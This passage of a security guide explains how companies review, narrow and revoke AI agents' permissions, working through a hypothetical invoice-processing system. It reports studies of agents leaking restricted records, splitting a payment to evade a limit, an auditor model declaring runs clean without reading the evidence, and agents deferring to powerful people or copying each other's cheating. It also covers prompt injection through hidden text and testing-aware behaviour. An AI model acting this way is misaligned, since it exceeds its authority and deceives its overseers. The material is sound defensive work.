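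A reviewer should count an action as reachable unless software outside the models blocks it, even if another agent ought to refuse it. Ma and colleagues tested whether agents would refuse, using an assistant agent that passed employees' questions to specialist agents in human resources, finance and security. The specialists could read restricted records that the employees could not. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, across ten models. The specialists had a way to ask what the employee was allowed to see, but none used it in any run. They never disclosed pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of the 30 human-resources runs.

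OpenAI suggests a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision. The procurement agent could register a fraudulent firm and have the payments agent send that firm $10,000, possibly more than once. A reviewer would not see this by examining any one of the 11 permissions alone.

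### Granted, used and needed

The reviewer then compares the agent's permissions with what it has done and what its purpose requires. In the previous 90 days, the agent handled 2,400 invoices.

| Permission | Uses in 90 days | Does the work need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | 2,400 | Yes | Keep |
| Read supplier records | 2,400 | Yes | Keep |
| Read delivery records | 2,310 | Yes | Keep |
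| Change an invoice's status | 2,400 | Yes | Keep |
| Ask the payments agent to pay | 2,260 | Yes | Keep |
| Ask the supplier agent to register a supplier | 9 | Yes | Keep, with a person approving each registration |
| Record year-end accruals | 0 | Yes, in December and January | Grant for those two months only |
| Read the finance team's shared mailbox | 1,870 | No | Remove |
| Read supplier contracts | 0 | No, the legal department now checks them | Remove |
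| Create payments directly | 0 | No, it was a one-day exception | Remove |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | 0 | No, it came with a connector update | Remove |

The agent used seven permissions and needs seven, but these are different sets. If U is the set it used, and G and N are again the sets granted and needed, then

|G| = 11, |U| = 7, |N| = 7, |U ∩ N| = 6.

Accruals are costs that a company has incurred but not yet recorded as bills. The agent last recorded them in January, so a 90-day report lists its permission to do so as unused. If the company removed every permission listed as unused, it would be right to remove three of them, but it would also remove the accrual permission, and the agent would fail in December, when the finance team is busiest.

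Reviewing the whole year's log wouldn't solve the problem. It would show the accruals, but also the day the payments agent broke down and the procurement agent created payments itself. Although the log records both as occasional use, the owner knows that the accruals will recur and that the procurement agent shouldn't create payments again.

The mailbox is the opposite case. An engineer connected it in the spring while looking for a missing invoice and recorded no reason. Invoices already arrive with requests from other agents, and the mailbox also contains salary questions and letters from the bank. The usage report still makes it look essential, because the agent now opens it for more than three-quarters of invoices. That shows only that the mailbox is convenient or that the model tends to consult whatever it can reach.

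Usage data still helps reviewers decide where to look. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends using activity logs to find unused permissions. People then judge what the logs don't show, such as whether upcoming work will need one of those permissions. The guidance gives less detail on access that an agent uses constantly without justification, which a search for unused permissions will always miss.

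### Changes that leave the permission list alone

A new model or new instructions can make an agent act differently with the same permissions, so the review also covers the agent's history of changes.

The reviewer finds 12 changes to the procurement agent since launch. Five were tool changes, which account for the five added permissions. The other seven don't appear in the agent's permission list: one model replacement, three edits to the agent's instructions and three more agents allowed to call it.

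The agent opened the shared mailbox for about 30% of invoices before the new model arrived in June, and for 78% afterward. One edit to the instructions told it to "resolve exceptions without escalating where possible". This gives the agent more discretion without granting it new permissions. An engineer may have added it in response to complaints about delays.

At launch, only the assistant agent could send invoices to the procurement agent, but the warehouse, travel and marketing agents now can too. These three agents can therefore trigger payments, although no one changed the procurement agent's own permissions. The reviewer needs to check incoming connections as well as outgoing ones, because a permission that was sound when one trusted agent could use it may be too broad now that four can.

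### Sampling delegation chains

The reviewer also examines a sample of past invoices, because permissions show only what the agents could do. For each one, the reviewer follows the log from the employee's request through each agent to the payment, and checks that the agents' actions fit the original task.

The reviewer selects 30 chains at random and finds no faults. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a share p of all chains has a fault, the chance that 30 random ones all look clean is

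(1 − p)^30.

If the fault rate were about 9.5%, a sample of 30 would still have a 5% chance of showing no faults. A clean sample of 30 could therefore occur even if more than 200 of the 2,400 invoices had faults. Ruling out a fault rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take a clean sample of about 300 chains.

Choosing some chains for their risk finds more problems. The reviewer picks another 30 that involve new suppliers, amounts close to the limit, refused requests or recently added callers. Three have problems. Two contain $6,000 payments for the same $12,000 invoice, which the agent split to stay under the payments agent's limit. The third began with the marketing agent instead of an employee. It was allowed because whoever added that agent to the call list left out the condition that an employee must have started the task.

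Every action in these three chains was within somebody's permissions, so the first four steps of the review couldn't have found the chains. To estimate how common such problems are, the company needs the random sample, because the reviewer chose the targeted sample by looking for them.

### Deciding, removing and testing

The owner and the reviewer keep five permissions unchanged, narrow two and remove four. They also withdraw the instruction about exceptions, require requests from the marketing agent to be tied to an employee's task, and have the payments agent add up all payments for an invoice before comparing the total with its limit. Because a person now approves registrations, the agent can no longer both introduce a fraudulent firm and get it paid. The worst outcome it can cause is now a wrong payment to a registered supplier.

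An agent's owner shouldn't be the only person who approves its access, because someone who depends on the agent's output has reason to keep that access broad. The managers responsible for the mailbox and the supplier register should also approve access to them. AWS recommends timestamped findings, a record of what the company did about each one, and a sign-off for every review. It would also help to record why the company kept a permission, so that the next reviewer can tell whether someone decided to keep it or it was simply never removed.

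Removing a permission from a list may not remove the access. OpenAI points out that ending a task might not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The reviewer therefore attempts each of the four removed actions twice, once with a new token and once with a token issued before the change. The payment test uses a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, in case the payment goes through.

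Five of the eight attempts fail, as they should. The old token still opens the mailbox because it hasn't expired. Both attempts to create a payment also succeed, because the agent inherits that permission from a template it shares with other finance agents. This can also happen in Microsoft's directory, where an administrator can let agents automatically inherit every permission of a given type from their template, including those added later. The company gives the procurement agent its own template, revokes the old token and repeats the tests, and all eight attempts fail.

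The reviewer must also check that the agent can still work. The company replays 50 past invoices in a test environment, and 49 go through. In the other case, the supplier had explained a price difference in an email to the shared mailbox, and the agent now passes the question to a person. The owner accepts this as a reasonable consequence of closing the mailbox. The accruals permission needs its own test before December.

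A removal can hold while agents continue the same behavior in another way. Ma and colleagues fixed a simulated company in which several service agents had together exceeded a shared limit on customer credits. After the fix, none of 20 runs broke the limit. But retesting only the original fault would have missed that, in some runs, a credit that finance had rejected came back as a request from another agent with authority to approve it.

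Retiring an entire agent needs similar care because it can have several accounts. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft systems, checks for agents whose main identity is still active after a company has disabled their mailbox and chat account. Such an agent looks retired to its colleagues but can still get tokens.

### How often to review

AWS recommends reviewing agents more often if they have broad permissions, tools that change things, or write access to live data, and less often if they only provide information. It doesn't prescribe intervals for these formal reviews, but suggests checking automated findings weekly and sending an alert as soon as anyone changes an agent's permissions. It reasons that automated scans alone can cover every agent daily but produce findings that nobody acts on, and that manual reviews alone happen too seldom to catch drift in time.

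These criteria could underrate the assistant agent, which has modest permissions but can trigger payments. A company should judge risk by effective reach instead. The invoice company might then review all three agents quarterly and conduct only a yearly review of an agent that answers cafeteria menu questions.

Scheduled reviews also miss sudden changes. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to an environment that could change its impact. When a connector gains a new action, the company should block that action until the responsible person has reviewed it. With this rule, the company would have caught the procurement agent's permission to edit bank details on the day it was added.

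### What current products let reviewers do

Okta's *Certify AI agents* describes one review that starts from an application and covers the people who can use it and the agents linked to it, and another that starts from an agent and covers the resources it can reach. The review that starts from an agent became generally available in September 2026, according to Okta's release notes. An administrator can regularly ask whether all the agents belonging to one person or group still need their connections, and disable or remove any connections they don't need.

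The first kind matters because some agents act with their users' authority. According to Okta's *Govern access to AI agents*, an agent linked to an application can act there only for a user who is signed in. A company therefore has to review the agent's users to limit the agent.

Microsoft relies more on expiry. Its customers can give agents bundles of permissions, called access packages, that end on a set date. The sponsor gets a warning and can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends, according to Microsoft, whereas an ordinary permission continues until someone removes it. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* recommends these packages in place of permanent direct grants. However, a sponsor who overlooks an email can stop a process that the company depends on.

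Packages also work best when they are small. In one type of Microsoft review, the reviewer approves or denies a package as a whole, and denial removes everything it granted, according to *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* on Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. If one package held all 11 of the procurement agent's permissions, a reviewer who wanted to remove its mailbox access would have to remove its invoice access too.

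Regular checks on whether an agent should still exist are newer. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) staff told customers that such checks could be done only manually. The company has since documented a preview of policies for periodic reconfirmation. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, another preview policy warns an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent that ran only at year end would therefore be disabled by spring but would still exist at the next year end. Its sponsor would need help from an administrator or technical owner to turn it back on.

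A reviewer using Microsoft's directory can see an agent's description, status, sponsors, permissions and sign-ins in one place. That covers the first steps of the procurement review well. Tracing the agent's effective reach takes more work, because the reviewer must combine the permissions of several agents with the lists of which agents may call which others. Okta's lists of permitted calls would supply part of this information, but they would not cover the shared folder.

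### An AI auditor

Reading delegation chains is slow, and AI can do some of it. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built an auditing agent and tested it on 100 recorded runs of simulated company workflows. In 44 of the runs, the failure that the workflow was designed to provoke had occurred. The auditor received the messages, tool calls, results, policies and permissions, but not the answers or the simulation's code.

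For each problem, it had to state where the failure started, how it spread, which rule it broke and what would fix it. It also had to cite steps in the record with exact quotations, and software checked that these existed. The researchers compared several models, and also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simple request for a free-text report.

| Auditor | Designed failures found, of 44 | Other runs flagged, of 56 | Findings with traceable citations |
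|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 |

The free-text reports named a risk in all 44 runs, but the counting software missed one of them. The strict format therefore didn't help the model detect more failures, but it made the findings much easier to check because a reviewer could go straight to the relevant steps. A traceable citation shows that the quoted evidence exists, not that the finding is right.

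Like a manager who approves everything, Grok reported nothing in 72 of the 100 runs. Its activity record shows that it often issued commands to inspect the evidence, then declared the run clean before the output arrived. A company that used such an auditor would usually get a reassuring report. Planting known failures among the real records, as Ma and colleagues did, would expose the problem.

AI reviewers may also defer to powerful people. In another of the experiments, agents investigated an outage after someone wrongly blamed an outside vendor. They repeated the false accusation in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over them. Enterprises would be prudent not to tell an auditing agent which executive sponsors the agent under review.

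The 33 flagged runs in which the designed failure hadn't occurred matter most for reviewers' workload, and they were not simply false alarms. In one of the four that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, an assistant told an employee that human resources had confirmed a colleague's transfer when it had only asked a follow-up question. In a later set of 100 runs, they assessed 30 findings beyond the designed failures and judged 28 to be real problems. Half of the 28 were risks related to the designed failures, and half were operational failures, such as blocked work. The other two findings were leads without an established consequence.

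Someone still has to read the auditor's reports, and many have little to do with access. If the auditor flagged the procurement agent's invoices at the same rate as the simulated workflows, 33 in 56, the sample of 60 chains would produce about 35 reports, which would take about six hours to read at ten minutes each. Auditing all 2,400 invoices would produce about 1,400 reports and nearly 240 hours of reading. The real rate would probably be lower, because the simulated workflows were built to go wrong. The auditor flagged 29 of 100 records from other researchers' agent systems. Even at that rate, the reports from a full audit would take more than 100 hours to read. Nobody checked the auditor's clean verdicts on those records against known answers, so its rate of missed failures there is unknown.

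Many of the findings also share a cause. Of the 33 runs, 16 came from a single contract-review workflow that kept losing the record of who had reviewed the contract. The auditor flagged every run of that workflow. Grouping reports by cause would let a reviewer deal with all 16 by fixing one handoff.

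## Can checks at run time replace periodic reviews?

An agent can obtain a permission, use it and lose it between two reviews. Suppose that at 11:00 on a November day, the procurement agent gets permission to edit a supplier's bank details. It changes an account number at 11:02 and loses the permission at 11:10. In January, the reviewer's list of current permissions won't include this one, and only the log will show that the agent had it.

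Access can also stop being justified within hours. *Beyond Human Identity* (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026), an article for the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, describes a procurement agent with approval to buy cloud infrastructure. The approval is sound at 9:00 but outdated by 11:30, perhaps because the company has canceled the project. A quarterly review comes too late in either case, which is the main argument for checking access whenever an agent uses it.

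### Ninety days or ten minutes

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, measures exposure by multiplying an agent's speed, v, by the time its credential keeps working, L:

exposure = v × L.

Suppose an attacker controls the payments agent and can make one payment per second. If the company discovers unneeded access only at its next 90-day review, L can reach 7,776,000 seconds. With a ten-minute token, L is at most 600 seconds, so the exposure is 12,960 times smaller. The attacker could still make 600 payments of up to $10,000 each, for a total of up to $6 million.

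The ten-minute figure assumes that someone has told the authorization server to refuse the agent's next token request. Otherwise the agent can keep getting new tokens, 12,960 of them in 90 days, and the exposure is the same as with a single 90-day token. A short lifetime therefore limits a thief who copies a token and can't renew it, but it doesn't limit an agent with standing access.

Parakhin also proposes limiting the number of operations each token allows. A token might allow five payments, after which the agent must get another token from the server. Once the company revokes the permission, the agent can make at most five more payments, however fast it works. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent performed 6,000 unauthorized operations before a time-limited token expired, but only 50 with a token limited to 50 operations. Both results follow directly from the simulation's settings. The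 limit also applies to each permission separately, so several agents in a chain can together exceed it.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

Continuous authorization means repeatedly deciding, while an agent works, whether it should keep its authority. The idea is older than AI agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases the decision on evidence about the agent, such as test results and monitoring records.

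A person first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Software then checks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning genuine and up to date, and whether it applies to present conditions. If E is all the available evidence and X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the usable evidence is

E* = {e ∈ E : e is valid and e applies to X}.

This evidence supports claims such as "the agent matches invoices reliably". The company's policy sets permissions and limits based on the supported claims. These can shrink or grow but never exceed the ceiling.

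The procurement agent received a new model in June. The company's tests of the old model are still genuine, but they don't apply to the new one. If no other evidence supports the claim about matching invoices, the policy might let the agent go on reading records but require a person to approve its payment requests until the new model passes the tests. This restriction would take effect without anyone having to notice a problem first. The company had no such system in June, so the agent kept all its permissions, and its use of the shared mailbox more than doubled.

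Each change in authority also advances a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. Suppose the procurement agent gets an action approved in epoch 41, but its authority shrinks before it acts. The epoch is now 42, so the enforcement point rejects the old approval, and the agent has to apply again under the new limits.

Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker.

| Change | Result |
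|---|---|
| A less-tested model replaces the agent's model | Authority shrinks |
| The market enters conditions outside those tested | The maximum order falls from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent loses live trading until conditions return to normal |
| Two policies respond to the same change | One allows $1,000 and no live trading; the other allows $5,000 and keeps live trading |
| The color theme of a dashboard changes | Authority stays the same |
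| Authority shrinks after an order's approval | The gateway rejects the order before it reaches the broker |

The prototype behaved as designed, but Shajari wrote the framework, the software and the tests, and did not compare the prototype with rival systems. For the model-replacement test, Shajari reports only the direction of the change, not its size.

The system also depends on noticing changes, because an agent keeps its old authority if no monitor reports a change or nobody has recorded which evidence the change affects. Test results can mislead if an agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. An attacker could also fake signs of trouble to reduce an agent's authority and interrupt its work.

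### The Cloud Security Alliance model

Mukhija and Gupta's model has five parts. Each agent has its own identity and short-lived credentials. The company records delegation chains and narrows authority at each step. Software checks each privileged request against the agent's registered purpose and then against current conditions, such as the sensitivity of the data. The company's trust in an agent changes with the agent's behavior. When trust falls, the company can narrow permissions, require stronger verification, pause the work until a person approves it, or revoke access.

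Shajari's system can reduce an agent's authority when the agent gets a new model, before it does anything unusual. Mukhija and Gupta's purpose check could stop a well-tested agent from misusing a permission it validly holds. Their example is an agent for billing disputes that starts exporting customer records for what looks like segmentation analysis. A company could use both, using evidence to set the agent's limits and purpose to decide which requests to allow within them.

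The purpose check is the hardest part to build, and Mukhija and Gupta neither explain how software would make that judgment nor report any tests. They also argue that novelty can't serve as an alarm because agents do new things all the time, yet they list unexpected tool use among the reasons to lower trust, so a company would have to work out which unexpected actions matter.

### What a review still has to decide

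Run-time checks enforce the current policy but can't establish whether it is still right. The rule that let the procurement agent read contracts stayed in place after the legal department took over contract checks, so a run-time check would still have let the agent read them. A purpose check would have allowed it too if the agent's registered purpose still included checking contracts.

Shajari's two trading policies show the same limitation. They gave an agent different authority on the same evidence, so a person must still choose between the policies. Shajari also leaves people to set the ceiling on that authority. Mukhija and Gupta write that established controls, including access reviews, "remain necessary".

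Alerts for unusual behavior can also miss gradual change. Suppose the procurement agent's use of the shared mailbox had risen by four percentage points a month, from 30% of invoices to 78% over a year. An alert that triggers when use rises ten points from one month to the next would never have gone off. Comparing every month with the first would catch the rise, but the company would need to update that baseline whenever the agent's work legitimately changed, and deciding when to do so requires the same judgment as a review.

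Run-time checks can therefore take over much of the work of limiting access and detecting misuse, but a person still has to decide what the agent is for and what that purpose requires.

### Reviews triggered by events

A middle course is to rely mainly on the change-triggered reviews that OpenAI recommends. The procurement agent went through 12 changes in its first year and got a new owner. Reviewers would have had 13 narrow questions to answer, such as whether the marketing agent should be able to start a payment. The people who made each change would still have remembered why. The company could also reduce the agent's authority automatically when a risky change occurs and restore it after the review.

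Some important events, such as the legal department's new role, don't appear in the systems that run agents. Managers could report them but would forget some, so the company would still need full reviews, though probably less often.

If too many events triggered reviews, reviewers would again approve everything. When an engineer adjusts an agent's instructions every day, the company can't review each change carefully. It might review only edits that give the agent more discretion, such as the instruction for the procurement agent to avoid escalating exceptions.

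### Why revocation can leave access behind

To cut off an agent, a company has to both stop its work and revoke its authority, but revoking one token may not revoke those derived from it. *RFC 8693* specifies that OAuth Token Exchange doesn't tightly link the original token to the new one, and that passing on a revocation is not a general property of the protocol. The payments agent's T3 may therefore keep working after the company revokes the procurement agent's T2.

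Revocation is even harder if a service can validate a token without contacting the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests making such tokens last only about five minutes and refusing to refresh them after a revocation, which means the revocation takes effect after some delay. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains in which agents narrow a token's permissions without contacting the issuer.

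Work already in progress may not need a token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown in which a controller receives confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes its token and detects that its program has exited. But the task has already placed a job in a queue elsewhere, and a remote worker can still carry it out.

The proposed solution is to retire the original grant so that nobody can obtain new authority under it. Every service that can cause an effect then sets a "fence", a rule that rejects further actions under the retired grant. The company must also account for messages in transit between services. If it can't, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate instead of assuming success.

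In Zhu and Wang's tests, a job scheduled before the shutdown still took effect in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one run that retired the grant without a fence. Both runs that retired the grant and used a fence blocked the job. The tests were small and used no real service providers, and the method requires every service involved to cooperate.

### Revoking the procurement agent's authority in mid-task

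Suppose the procurement agent holds T2 until 13:00 and has obtained T3, which lets the payments agent pay the cleaning contractor until 11:30. At 11:08, the payments agent submits the $4,800 payment, and the bank queues it for 11:20. At 11:10, the company discovers that hidden text in a delivery record has taken control of the procurement agent.

| Step | What it prevents | What could still happen |
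|---|---|---|
| Block new tokens for the procurement agent and for this task | Renewals and further handovers | The procurement agent uses T2 |
| Revoke T2 and stop the procurement agent | Further work by that agent | The payments agent uses T3 |
| Find T3 in the authorization server's log and revoke it | New payments under T3 | The bank makes the queued payment |
| Have the bank's interface cancel the queued payment and refuse others from this task | Payments the bank has not yet made | The cancellation arrives too late |

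The block on new tokens comes first because the procurement agent could otherwise replace T2 as soon as the company revoked it. The block must cover the whole task because the assistant agent holds T1 until 17:00 and could start another handover. The second and third steps take effect immediately only at services that check with the authorization server or receive notice of the revocation.

The company should treat the payment as unresolved until the bank confirms its status. If the money has gone, the company will have to try to recover it, because revocation won't bring it back. The payments agent can continue with unrelated invoices under other grants, but the procurement agent's remaining invoices must wait for a person or a clean replacement.

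### Asking a person to approve each action

A company can try to prevent such emergencies by having a person approve each action before it happens, but the evidence suggests people do this poorly when they have to do it often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine requests for permission, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

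Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may think harder about a plan, or a plan may contain more to disagree with.

People asked to approve each action can allow too much even when fatigue is unlikely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the ones that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since most people were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight.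 But about a third also let it read private messages.

Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. When they were later asked about actions outside the task, they approved two-thirds of them.

A request can also look harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps, as in the salary-file leak. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The request doesn't show what the file contains.

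One study tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 people, who made 960 decisions. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. A full log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%, and a short statement of the combined effect, linked to the evidence, reduced it to 24.2%. The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance. People who saw the statement took about twice as long as those who saw the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% versus 91.7%).

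Some users avoid the prompts entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports, including 80 that involved automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A company therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an agent deserves more authority.

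*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ways to ask people for approval less often, such as grouping related actions, approving a whole plan, or interrupting only when an agent crosses a set boundary. In the 90 days before its review, the procurement agent made 2,260 payment requests and 9 requests to register suppliers. A person who had to approve every payment would see about 25 requests a day and might soon stop reading them. Requests to register suppliers come only once every ten days on average, so a person could check each one properly. The approval prompt should explain that, once registered, the firm could receive payments of up to $10,000 each.

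## How do companies' practices compare with what authorities ask?

Official guidance also calls for a person to approve the most consequential actions, but it would keep agents from taking many of those actions at all. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advised organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

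Under this advice, the invoice company could probably let the procurement agent match invoices to purchase orders. The payments agent's permission to send $10,000 without a person's approval is harder to justify because payments are difficult to reverse. The agencies ask organizations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they set no monetary threshold for "low-risk".

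### Why the agencies are cautious

The agencies doubt that anyone can yet test agents well enough to trust them with more. They write that test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They also consider the relevant standards immature. Until testing and standards improve, they want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

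In one hypothetical case, an agent installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider does too.

### What the agencies recommend

The agencies want agents to receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. An agent should prove its identity before each privileged call and prove that it is running unmodified code. A central policy service should decide whether to allow each request. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions, or delegate work without an expiry time and a record of the delegation chain. The agencies also recommend separating roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the invoice process, this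 would mean that an agent that reads suppliers' emails can't also make payments.

For communication, the authorities recommend mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. Agents should also sign commands and check that messages are intact and recent, so that an attacker can't, for example, resend an old payment request. Moderate-stakes actions should need approval from several agents, and high-stakes actions should also need approval from a person.

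Approval by several agents may add less protection than it seems to. If three agents run the same model and read the same forged invoice, they may all make the same mistake. In Vaid's experiments, agents also copied one another's cheating. A second agent that checks different evidence, such as the delivery record, would add more protection.

The agencies advise organizations to record prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and actions, along with every change to an agent's identity or privileges. They also recommend auditing privilege changes regularly for drift, comparing agents' stated intentions with their behavior, and using several independent monitoring systems. They say agents should have no write access to logs, and deleting logs should require a person's approval. Either rule would have stopped the patching agent. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can become large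 and repetitive. Recording prompts and reasoning also conflicts with OpenAI's advice to minimize private content.

The guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, but some of these controls cover high-stakes actions. The agencies note that agents already operate in defense and critical infrastructure, so the guidance is also meant for organizations that have gone further than it recommends.

### OpenAI's case for widening access

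OpenAI's August 2026 guide agrees with much of this. It also recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task and requiring an independent check before the agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. But it doesn't restrict agents to low-risk work. It says a company should limit an agent's access to what a clearly defined purpose requires while confidence in the agent is still developing, and can consider expanding that access as it gains evidence that the limits work.

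OpenAI argues that controls that obstruct legitimate work can discourage adoption or push people toward less governed alternatives. It therefore wants operators to know which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

In the guide, each increase in access has to pass an "expansion gate". To raise the payments agent's limit from $10,000 to $50,000, the invoice company would first document how the agent could fail or be abused at the higher limit, what could influence its decisions, and which payments need approval. It would also confirm that someone had approved the change and that its monitoring and recovery plans could handle a $50,000 mistake. OpenAI recommends that companies practice responding to incidents, including an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before they allow broad autonomy.

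OpenAI and the agencies agree more than their headline advice suggests, since both recommend deploying agents in phases and increasing access and autonomy as evaluations justify it. Their main disagreement is that the agencies want caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature across the field, whereas OpenAI would let a company act on evidence from its own deployment.

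Their incentives differ too. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits when companies give them more to do. Security agencies may take some of the blame for a breach, but they are unlikely to be blamed when a company doesn't automate work that it could have.

### Evidence that would favor one position

OpenAI asks for evidence about limits, and a company can test many limits without predicting how the model will behave. If the bank's interface rejects every payment above $10,000, it will still do so after the agent gets a new model. The agencies' doubts about evaluation apply much less to such tests.

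But a working limit doesn't show that the agent will make good decisions within it, so the company also needs a record of outcomes. If the payments agent makes 3,000 payments and careful checks find no errors, the calculation used for the clean sample of delegation chains gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

If a clean record indicates that an agent gets at most about 1 in 1,000 payments wrong, and the company can lose no more than $10,000 on each, the expected loss is at most about $10 per payment. Raising the limit to $500,000 raises that maximum expected loss to about $500. A clean record therefore justifies a small increase in access better than a large one.

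This calculation also assumes that future payments will resemble past ones. An attacker chooses which invoices to forge, and a higher limit makes a convincing forgery more worthwhile. Using dummy accounts, the company would need to give the agent the wider access it plans to grant and test it against deliberate attacks.

The most useful evidence would come from comparing similar companies that widen agents' access at different speeds. Researchers could measure the harm per thousand tasks, including harm from agents that employees run without approval. The evidence would favor OpenAI's approach if widening access gradually caused little extra harm and strict limits led to many more unapproved agents. It would favor the agencies' approach if safeguards that passed tests kept failing in use, or if agents caused serious losses through actions their limits allowed.

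### NIST's unfinished work

The agencies are waiting for standards to mature, and NIST is doing some of the standards work on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began seeking comments on agent security in January 2026 with the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026). In February, Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on agents' identity and authorization.

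The paper proposes a project that would start with agents inside enterprises, where companies have more control over both the agents and the systems they use. Possible uses it suggests are everyday office work, security analysis and software development. The project would eventually produce a practice guide with examples built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products. The three invoice agents would fit this scope, but an agent that the cleaning contractor runs to submit its invoices probably would not, because the project leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

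The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a description of a November conference session. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the identity project, has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. CAISI also planned sessions to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls the identity project "potential", while the session description calls it "planned".

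The practice guide is therefore still some way off, but NIST has published related material. Its August blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on the comments, argues that companies should build on existing identity standards instead of returning to old habits such as shared passwords. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, a subject that Booth and colleagues had included in their plans. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a second blog post, followed in October.

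A separate NIST project would adapt the SP 800-53 control catalogue to different kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed sets of adapted controls, called overlays, including one for single agents and another for systems with several agents. NIST published the concept in August 2025, but the only draft so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026.

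NIST renamed this project, formerly "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", in October 2026, after an executive order of September 29 told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Despite the new name, the controls are not limited to systems more capable than people.

### Which texts are binding?

None of the guidance specific to AI agents is binding in itself. The agencies describe theirs as general material, and OpenAI's guide is a company's advice. Some older rules do apply to agents' access, though they were written with other software in mind.

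| Text | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners | Nobody | Recommendations only |
| OpenAI's guide | Nobody | Recommendations only |
| NIST's concept paper and planned overlays | Nobody at present | Questions and proposals |
| SP 800-53, control AC-6 | US federal agencies | Least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf |
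| HIPAA Security Rule | US health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Access to electronic health records only for people and software with granted rights |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | EU financial firms | Access limited to what legitimate, approved functions need |
| EU AI Act | Organizations using high-risk AI systems | Human oversight, and logs kept for at least six months |

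The 2003 HIPAA rule explicitly mentions software, so a hospital can't argue that the rule covers only its staff when an AI agent opens patients' records. But a general duty to restrict access doesn't specify how permissions should narrow when that agent asks another agent for help.

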